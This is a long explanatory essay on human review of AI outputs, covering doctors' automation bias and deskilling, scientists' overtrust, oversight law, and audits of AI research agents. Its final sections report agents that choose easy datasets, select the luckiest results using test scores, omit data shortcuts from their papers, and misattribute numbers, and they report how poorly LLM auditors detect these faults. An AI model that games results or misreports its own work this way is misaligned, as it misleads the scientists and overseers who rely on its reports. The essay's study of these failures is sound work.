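One proposed explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a suggested answer and adjust it too little. A study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 tested this by varying when the AI's answer appeared. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. They followed the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics. The effect appeared even among physicians and was particularly strong when the answer came with an explanation written by an LLM.

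The same study found that fluent explanations made wrong answers more convincing to members of the public. LLM explanations raised their accuracy the most when the AI was right, by about 13%, and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, by about 21%. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even if its explanation was convincing. Medical students followed wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced people the explanation itself may become part of the evidence.

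These results don't support the common assumption that an AI's explanations let users catch its errors. An explanation can help only users who are able to judge it, and even physicians may be less likely to judge it if they see it first.

A run of early correct answers may also build trust. Dratsch and colleagues designed their study with this in mind, but they did not include a group that saw wrong suggestions from the start, so they couldn't measure how much the ten correct suggestions mattered. Doctors also followed wrong advice when Gaube and colleagues presented right and wrong advice in random order, so an early run of correct answers isn't necessary for doctors to make this mistake.

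Another likely reason is that verifying a suggested diagnosis may take a doctor nearly all the work that the AI was meant to save. Some evidence supports this. Wrong advice made doctors' diagnoses much worse on X-rays where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss things. In one difficult case, the doctors had to magnify the image and adjust the contrast to find the right diagnosis.

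An eye-tracking study gives more direct evidence about how clinicians check AI results. Ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. With the prompts, the readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They apparently searched less where the AI had marked nothing. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but unlike most of the others, it measured what readers did as well as what they concluded.

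Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking may also explain why AI helps more with some tasks than with others. A radiologist can quickly check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Checking a complete diagnosis written by an LLM, however, requires much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by varying only the effort of checking.

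In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave several reasons for changing a BI-RADS category after seeing an AI's assessment, and none dominated. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so these answers are weaker evidence than an experiment. But they suggest that the same display can prompt one resident to look again and reassure another who should have looked again too.

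### Ignoring good advice

Doctors also reject advice that would have helped them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, and the others could not use GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median diagnostic reasoning scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The doctors with GPT-4 spent 519 seconds per case and the others spent 565, which was also not a significant difference.

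GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez, 16 points higher than the doctors who had access to it. The doctors may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The researchers proposed these explanations but did not test them. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, which gave credit for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. An LLM does this thoroughly, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may not write everything down.

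The mammography pilot gives more direct evidence that radiologists relied on the AI too little. When they disagreed with it, they were wrong 70% of the time. Across all decisions, they were right 64% of the time and the AI 73%, so they would have done better by always following it. Warning them to be more sceptical could have made their results worse if they had then rejected more correct suggestions along with the wrong ones.

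Doctors find it hard to tell an AI's correct suggestions from its wrong ones. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a Japanese study, ten physicians judged whether an AI's suggestions were correct for each of 20 cases. They judged correctly 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Making this judgement didn't improve their diagnoses. They diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 46% for ten physicians who weren't asked to judge the AI. When the first group misjudged the AI, they got only 21% of the diagnoses right, compared with 54% when they judged it correctly.

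A doctor who can't tell good advice from bad will accept some wrong suggestions and reject some right ones. Making doctors trust AI more or less overall mostly replaces one kind of error with the other. Long use may make advice even harder to judge if doctors lose the skills they need to do so.

AI assistance can also improve doctors' overall accuracy even if they sometimes accept wrong advice. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of cases with the assistant and 62% without it. The comparison group could not use any reference material, so the benefit over normal practice is probably smaller. To detect both this gain and the harm to patients from wrong suggestions, a hospital would need to measure average accuracy and how often its doctors follow wrong suggestions.

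### Scientists

The evidence on scientists comes mostly from surveys and first-hand accounts, which are weaker than the experiments with doctors. For *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built an LLM system that helps researchers write systematic reviews, which are meant to find and summarise all the studies on a question. The system stops at several points until a person has reviewed its draft. After a short trial, 22 of 63 users (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking.

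The users were postgraduate students, researchers and people from industry, and the survey recorded what they said they would do. Some might not check as they had promised, while others might decide to check after all before publishing under their own names. The survey also can't show how many of the 22 would have accepted something false. But their answers show a weakness in compulsory review, since a researcher who is required to approve a summary can click to approve it without reading the studies behind it.

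A mistake in a systematic review can spread widely because other scientists use such reviews instead of reading every study themselves. An LLM's summary of the literature looks much the same whether or not anyone has checked it, so a reader has to open a study to find out whether the summary misreports it. Doctors face the same work when they check a complete diagnosis, but here it has to be repeated for every study in the review.

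LLMs can also fabricate references to papers that don't exist. Fabricated references are much easier to catch than misleading summaries, because searching for a title usually takes less than a minute. When one appears in a published paper, it suggests that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up. Even when every reference is real, some of the studies may not support what the paper says about them.

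Scientists can also accept an analysis tool without checking how well it works. In *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), Marai, Baaden and other data visualisation specialists describe examples from their own groups. In 2024, Marai's team began using bin2cell, a program that identifies cells in biological images, without checking whether anyone had validated it. They say they trusted it because it did something they needed and seemed to do it reasonably well. In 2025, several organisations were eager to use the team's own program for finding regions of interest in 3D microscope images, months before the team had finished validating it.

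Marai and colleagues also saw clinicians unconditionally trust a program that predicts individual patients' outcomes, in cases where the team knew some of the predictions were wrong. The program displayed similar past patients to show how it reached its predictions. The people who had helped build the program liked this feature, but the wider group of users neither used it nor saw its value, so it could not correct any overtrust among them.

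These anecdotes come from people who were arguing for more scepticism, and they don't show how common the behaviour is. They do suggest a reason for it that the experiments with doctors don't test. Busy researchers may adopt a tool because it gets a job done, and "works reasonably well" often means only that nothing has obviously gone wrong. If a program that counts cells makes moderate errors, they may never become obvious, because the counts will still look plausible and nobody will have a correct count to compare them with unless someone has checked a sample by hand.

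## Why does human review often miss AI errors?

To check an AI system's output well, a reviewer needs time for each check, some information that did not come from the AI, enough skill to recognise an error, and the authority to overrule the system without being punished for doing so. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a similar list by three specialists in hospital AI, who add that the reviewer must know how the system works.

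Hospitals often appoint a reviewer without meeting these conditions. Abulibdeh (2026) argues in *Who's really in the loop?*, an opinion article in *The Lancet*, that under time pressure, review often becomes a series of quick approvals that reassure people more than they protect them.

### Notes that take as long to check as to write

Hospitals buy AI scribes to save doctors' time, but a doctor who signs a note is responsible for what it contains. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, point out that doctors therefore spend considerable time verifying AI text even when its quality is high. All three have ties to healthPrecision, a company in this field.

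time saved = time to write the note − time to check the draft − time to correct it

Suppose a doctor takes six minutes to write a note. Skimming an AI draft takes one minute and saves five. Checking every sentence against what the patient said and correcting the errors might take six minutes, which saves nothing. If a manager has already filled the expected five minutes with another patient, the doctor only has time to skim. AHRQ says more generally that clinicians may have to review an AI tool's output less carefully to get the promised benefit.

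Skimming is hard to give up because it usually does no harm. *The doctor's blind spot* (mlib, 2026) reports that about 95% of AI-written notes in a pilot at the University of California, Davis, were free of significant errors. At that rate, a doctor with 20 notes a day would receive about one draft with a significant error daily.

Radiologists may soon have to choose between checking AI-drafted reports fully and saving time. In 2026 the FDA gave its "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up the agency's review but is not clearance, to two programs that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). A radiologist who reads the whole X-ray before approving the draft saves only the time it would take to type the report.

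### Why rare errors are hard to watch for

Complacency tends to grow when a system rarely fails, an effect that AHRQ calls the vigilance decrement. Some simple arithmetic shows what the job is like:

review time per error caught = time per check / (error rate × share of errors caught)

When AI errors are rare, reviewers get hardly any practice at recognising them. If each check takes two minutes and a reviewer catches half of the errors, an error rate of 10% means the reviewer catches one error every 40 minutes on average. At 1% it takes almost seven hours, and at 0.1% about 67 hours, or more than eight working days. Reviewers also usually get no feedback on the errors they miss, so from their own experience, checking seems pointless.

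A reviewer can catch a smaller share of errors without leaving patients worse off if the tool also makes fewer errors. In a hypothetical example, a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the reviewer, now less alert, catches 30% of the errors instead of 60%. The share of outputs with an uncaught error still falls, from 4% to 1.4%. But a software update or a new group of patients could push the error rate back up to 10% before the reviewer becomes more alert. Then 7% of outputs would contain an uncaught error, compared with 4% when the tool had the same error rate and the reviewer was more alert.

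### Information the AI does not have

A reviewer who sees only what the AI saw has little to check the AI's output against. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested this with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information, such as a patient's history, did. The AI had no access to that information, so a human reviewer can add it.

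Doctors can check an AI scribe's notes against their own memory of the visit, but using the scribe may weaken that memory, especially at the end of a busy day. People remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. AHRQ warns that clinicians who rely on scribes may therefore recall less about their patients than if they had written the notes themselves.

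Omissions are even harder for reviewers to catch. A wrong drug name is visible in the note, but a reviewer can restore a symptom that the scribe left out only by remembering it or listening to a recording.

### Colonoscopy and loss of skill

A reviewer also has to be able to do the task without the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether doctors lose this ability. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, then used it on only some days as part of a randomised trial.

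The researchers studied 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, about three months' worth from before AI was introduced and three from after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

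The trial randomised days with and without AI, but this comparison is between two periods, so any other change between them could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubts that people with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

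On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, although the difference may be due to chance. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 points. The same gain here would have brought the rate to about 36% if nothing else had changed. Perhaps a heavier workload or a different mix of patients lowered detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues propose instead that exposure to AI weakens doctors' performance without it, which would make AI look more helpful in trials than it is.

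Detection rates fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, though the second fall was not statistically significant. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which often happens by chance after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy did not change.

In a longer Japanese study, doctors did not become worse at detection without AI, and those who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Developers of the software were on the research team, so this result also needs independent confirmation.

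AI can also help beginners learn. In two field experiments by He, Li and colleagues (2025), AI input during training made medical novices more accurate at diagnosing lung cancer.

The Polish study is therefore weak evidence that doctors lose their skill, but it is a good reason to check whether they do. Losing unaided skill may not matter much for detection if the AI is always on and working. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that an AI device raised detection for doctors of all skill levels in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. But a doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI will probably also find fewer of those that the AI misses.

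### The thyroid nodule and the "clinician in the loop"

Even a skilled reviewer with plenty of time may have reasons not to overrule the AI. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, May 2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst on ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's finding, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrules it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. And if the lump turns out to be cancer, the delay harms the patient and the doctor may be liable.

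So the doctor has a personal reason to order the biopsy even when it is probably not in the patient's interest. Extra paperwork and the fear of a lawsuit can discourage doctors from overruling the AI as effectively as a ban would. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI who commented on the colonoscopy study, says that agreeing with the AI may seem less risky to doctors than defending a decision to overrule it.

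Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that putting a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Doctors become the final guarantors of systems whose workings they cannot inspect, when caring for patients already stretches their time and attention to the limit. In *Clinician in the AI Loop*, the consultancy Hardian Health argues that manufacturers use the clinician to pass risk on to their users.

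Doctors have always been responsible for how they use test results, even from machines they could not repair or explain. But laboratory tests usually come with a known error rate. Doctors who do not know how often an AI tool is wrong for the kind of patient they are treating can hardly decide when to distrust it.

The dispute reached the FDA in October 2026, in comments on its discussion paper. Provider groups that want developers held responsible for generative AI devices argued that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and health systems, wanted the rules to center on clinician oversight, patient safety and practicality.

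The American Hospital Association has made requests that are hard to reconcile. In an August 2026 letter, it urged the FDA not to create barriers to the adoption of decision-support software, which it described as only one of many inputs alongside the clinician's own judgement. If that judgement is the reason to regulate the software lightly, it becomes harder to argue that clinicians should not answer for the result.

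The FDA could require developers to do more testing and monitoring, but this would not settle who pays when a patient is injured. In the United States, that is mainly a question for the courts.

### When does review lower accuracy?

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two colleagues go much further than the *BMJ* article. They argue that once an AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having a doctor review its work will probably make the results worse. They expect this to happen in five kinds of work: taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.

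Simple algebra shows when they would be right. Let e be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review then removes e × c errors and adds (1 − e) × o new ones, so it improves accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × o

The table uses a reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors and overturns 5% of the right answers.

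| AI's error rate | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 16.0% |

A reviewer who corrects 40% of an AI's errors but overturns 5% of its right answers improves the results when the AI is wrong 20% of the time and worsens them when it is wrong 10% of the time. The break-even error rate is o / (c + o), or about 11% here, where c is the share of errors corrected and o is the share of right answers overturned. As the AI gets better, the reviewer has to be more reluctant to overrule it. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors does more harm than good if they overturn more than about one right answer in 250.

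In the pilot study on mammograms, the AI was wrong in 27% of cases. The radiologists corrected 28% of its wrong answers but also changed 22% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because the AI was right more often than not, they corrected only 7.6% of all answers and introduced errors into 16.1%. At these rates, their review would have improved accuracy only if the AI had been wrong more than 44% of the time.

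Checking a document may be different, because a doctor is unlikely to delete a correct fact that is also in the patient's chart. In the trial on discharge documents, clinicians caught 24 of 44 errors (55%). If they also wrongly changed 1% of the correct statements (a hypothetical figure), review would reduce the number of errors whenever more than about 2% of the statements were wrong.

The condition counts all mistakes equally, but some may do more harm than others. Suppose an uncorrected AI error does twice as much damage, on average, as a correct answer that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then the review in the table's second row prevents more harm than it causes (8.0 against 4.5), even though it lowers accuracy. The two shares also vary with the reviewer's workload and alertness, so a hospital cannot measure them once and assume they will stay the same.

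### How strong is the evidence against review?

Emanuel and colleagues rely partly on an analysis of 106 experiments that combined people with AI. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the combination improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. This is expected, because a reviewer who knows less than the AI tends to correct few errors and overturn many right answers.

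Their best-known medical figures, from the trial by Goh and colleagues, are less relevant. GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors who could use it, but those doctors did not receive GPT-4's finished answers to check. The trial therefore doesn't measure how many of GPT-4's errors a reviewer would correct or how many of its right answers a reviewer would change to wrong ones.

Another study compared OpenAI's o3 model with internists on very difficult cases. The model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 cases, while the doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset. Although the model left many errors to correct, doctors who solve so few of these cases alone would probably correct few of them, so review could still do harm.

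Almost all of the essay's evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that better performance on such tasks does not prove better outcomes for patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial is a reason for caution about evidence from written cases and simulations, but it does not test the essay's prediction because the AI assisted clinicians rather than working alone.

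Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in autonomous care. One heads an AI clinic company, and the other invests in that company and in OpenAI. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

### The case for keeping review

John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians currently "have to be in the loop." He doubted that people with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Patients' preferences are a reason to keep doctors involved, but they are not evidence that doctors will catch errors.

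There is better evidence that doctors and AI make different mistakes. UCSF's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a simulation that combined physicians' diagnoses with those of five LLMs on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups beat individual doctors, single LLMs, and groups of only doctors or only LLMs. The physicians had already given their diagnoses, so the AI's answers could not influence them. The result therefore supports asking a doctor for an independent opinion more than asking one to approve an AI's answer.

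Review can also limit the spread of an error. Tucker points out that a biased AI could make the same mistake on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. A reviewer who catches only a few cases may still reveal the bias if someone collects the reports.

Removing the reviewer would also create practical problems. Insurers have no category for paying for care without a clinician, and liability rules are written on the assumption that a person is supervising. Emanuel and colleagues expect autonomous AI to be ready for some kinds of work by 2030, but most of the payment and liability arrangements it would need do not exist yet.

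For now, the case for having a doctor review the AI's output is strongest where the doctor knows something the AI does not, where the AI is often wrong, or where one kind of error is much worse than the other. It is weakest where the AI has proved more accurate than doctors on real patients and the reviewer has only the data the AI had.

### What the law requires

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them, according to Toro-Tobon and colleagues. The three differ in how much of this is binding.

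The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules cover skill and authority well, but they set no minimum time for a check and do not protect a doctor who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong.

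Hospitals do not have to meet these duties yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.

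In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the EU's medical device rules the main framework for AI devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Lawmakers may therefore change how the AI Act's oversight duties apply to hospitals before those duties start.

US law has no equivalent general duty. Instead, the FDA exempts some decision-support software from regulation partly on the basis that a professional could check its advice, even if a busy doctor does not. In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA acknowledges that some users of generative AI devices may fail to recognise wrong outputs and may be harmed by relying on them, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

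Under the WHO's guidance on AI in health, first published in 2021, people should remain in control of medical decisions. The guidance is non-binding advice to governments.

### Who monitors a tool after launch?

Some failures are too rare for an individual doctor to notice. Suppose a tool's error rate rises from 1% to 2% after an update. A doctor who uses it on 20 patients a month would go from seeing an error about once every five months to about once every two or three months, which is still too seldom to notice a change. In a hospital where 200 doctors use the tool this way, errors would rise from 40 a month to 80. Even if the doctors noticed and reported only 40% of them, reports would rise from 16 a month to 32, and someone at the hospital who counted them could see the problem quickly.

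*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, divides supervision among three levels. The FDA or national accreditors can check whether a product works in general, a hospital has to check whether it works in its own environment, and the clinician has to judge whether it suits the patient. Much of the work currently falls to the clinician, who sees the fewest cases.

Hospitals want vendors to do more to measure how their devices perform after launch. In a December 2025 letter, the AHA (2025) asked the FDA for risk-based standards for how vendors and developers do this. It also asked the agency to address incentives and infrastructure, since hospitals face obstacles to measuring performance themselves.

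Vendors cannot always see the cause of a change either. Many generative AI products run on an LLM from another company, which may update it at any time. The FDA has asked how device makers should detect and evaluate such updates, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The options for handling changes range from noting them in the maker's quality records to getting FDA authorisation before they take effect. Makers could also agree with the FDA in advance on which changes they may make without a new application.

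A vendor can rerun standard tests after updating a model, but it usually does not know what happened to the patients. The hospital has that information in its records but may not know that the model has changed. Unless they share this information, the doctor who approves the outputs may be the only person able to notice a problem.

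## What goes wrong when AI agents carry out the research?

A doctor can check an AI-written note against a visit from the same day, but someone checking a paper by an AI agent usually has nothing to compare it with, because the agent ran the experiments alone, sometimes over several days.

Research agents are LLM systems that take a question and produce a scientific paper. Most of them work on machine learning, where every experiment runs on a computer. They propose an idea, write and run code, write up the results and, in some systems, review the paper. Developers differ in how much human checking they build in. The AI Scientist v2, an open-source system, can produce a paper without human help. Carl and Zochi, two closed-source systems, need an expert's approval before running experiments, before writing the paper and after finishing it.

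| Stage | What a person could check | What the finished paper may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Whether the question is new and the chosen data suit it | The methods and datasets that the agent rejected |
| Code | Whether the program does what the plan says | Shortcuts, such as using only part of the data |
| Experiments | Every run, including the failures | How many runs came before the reported one |
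| Paper | Whether each number comes from the experiment described | Which file a number came from |

Outsiders often cannot make these checks later. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems. Code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out to audit 188 collections of code and reports made by agents, but had to set aside 92 as unverifiable, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable.

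### Four possible faults in two systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah watched what two open-source systems did at each stage of the research. They invented a research problem for the test, because an LLM may have seen the answers to a well-known one in its training data. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule labels it "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The system has to develop a model that predicts the labels, and then write a paper about it.

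The researchers looked for four faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2: choosing easy datasets, training on the test data, reporting whichever measure looks best, and reporting only the luckiest result. Both systems used their default LLMs from 2025 or earlier, except that The AI Scientist v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code.

To test for the first fault, they offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty, listed in random order, and asked for four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. Random selection would produce that result about once in 4,845 runs. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its datasets from the easiest group when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, but only 18% when it could not. High previous scores suggest that a dataset is easy, so papers from this system would tend to make a new method look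 good.

The test for data leakage used deliberately wrong labels. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, even a model that has learned the hidden rule will match only about 80% of the labels. A higher score suggests that the model had access to the test labels. Agent Laboratory slightly exceeded this limit in one of its 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 scored 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth.

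The code showed that the systems had sometimes used only part of the data or generated new data of their own, though neither had trained on the test answers. Agent Laboratory did this in two runs and mentioned it in neither paper, and The AI Scientist v2 also left it out of some papers. A reader would see a perfect score on a named dataset and have no way of knowing that the model had been tested on something else.

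The systems were careless about which measures they reported, but Luo and colleagues found no evidence that they deliberately picked flattering ones. The researchers defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to items with many different shapes and the other to items with many colours, and corrupted the labels so that one came out lower. When the shape measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others, such as its training loss.

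### Picking the luckiest result

The fourth fault, clear in both systems, was that the LLM could see the test scores when choosing between versions of an experiment. Each system runs several versions, and the LLM scores them to decide which one to develop or report. A careful researcher makes this choice with validation data and uses the test data only once, at the end.

To find out whether the test scores affected which experiments the LLM chose, the researchers gave it sets of five experiments twice, first with their real results and then with the test scores reversed. In the reversed version, the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. An LLM that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same experiments both times.

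| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, real scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, real scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

The harm depends on how many versions the system tries and how large the test set is. Suppose an agent tries n equally good models with a true accuracy of a on a test set of m cases, and luck affects each model independently. The best score will be roughly

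a + z × √(a(1 − a) / m)

where z depends on n and is about 2.25 for 50 models. With a true accuracy of 70% and 100 test cases, the best of 50 models will score about 80%. With 10,000 test cases, it will score only about 71%. The fault therefore matters most in fields where data are scarce, such as medicine, and an agent can try 50 versions far more quickly than a person can.

Newer agents also select lucky results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test that the research institute Epoch AI published in October 2026. Agents in that test trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that fell outside the task.

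### Can an auditor find these faults?

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an LLM auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and planted faults by hand where the systems had not produced enough of them. The auditor was right 51% of the time, no better than chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80%.

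A human specialist might notice more in a paper than this LLM did, but some of the evidence isn't in the paper. If a paper reports one good result, readers can't tell from it whether the agent ran one experiment or 50.

Even with the logs and code, the auditor raised a false alarm on 30% of the projects without a fault, and it caught 78% of those with one. If only one project in ten had a given fault, about 22% of its alarms would be correct:

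(0.78 × 0.10) / (0.78 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 0.22

Such an auditor could help an editor decide which papers need a closer look, but not which to reject. The researchers want journals and conferences to require the logs and code for every AI-generated paper, but that would not reveal faults that don't show up in the logs.

### Nine newer agents and 135 papers

The most recent large test is *Into the Unknown* (2026). Scientists at US Department of Energy laboratories contributed unpublished ideas for follow-ups to their own work, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and listed the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. An LLM judge first checked whether each paper accurately described the agent's work. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed this check, and none met all the scientists' conditions.

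| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check, out of 15 | Average share of integrity criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | 0 each | 54.4% to 66.5% |

A paper failed the check if it missed even one of about 18 criteria, so one small discrepancy was enough to fail it. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of the criteria and passed with 73% of its papers. If its failures were independent, the expected pass rate would be about 67% (0.978¹⁸). Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4% of the criteria and passed with 27% of its papers, compared with 16% under the same calculation. The six weakest agents, however, missed at least a third of the criteria on average.

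GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, including its own. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the 135 papers again. It passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six, so the number of failures depends on which LLM does the judging. Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's two agents as the most accurate, so the ranking does not seem to come from GPT-6 Astra favouring its own company's models, although 30 papers are too few to rule that out.

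### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a mismatch between the paper and the code in 52% of the checks that compared them. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine. Only 1% of the checks for results typed directly into the code found any, so invented results were probably not the main reason papers failed integrity checks.

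They then checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or were not claims, and 158 came from the experiment that the paper described. The other 53 did not come from that experiment, but 47 of them appeared elsewhere in the agent's files. After adjustment for how the team chose the sample, about four in five unsupported numbers appeared elsewhere in the files.

| In the paper | In the agent's files |
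|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation of a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The result of the older method used for comparison |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| A multiplier of 1.57 for the number of quantum operations | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

The last example may be a coincidence, and coincidental matches are a serious problem for this finding. When the researchers changed numbers slightly so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched something in the files. A number that an agent made up would therefore often match something too, and almost the same share of the unsupported numbers did (47 out of 53, or 89%). Better evidence for misattribution is that most of the matches were to closely related results, such as a standard deviation in place of an average, and only a few were to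 unrelated lines such as timers.

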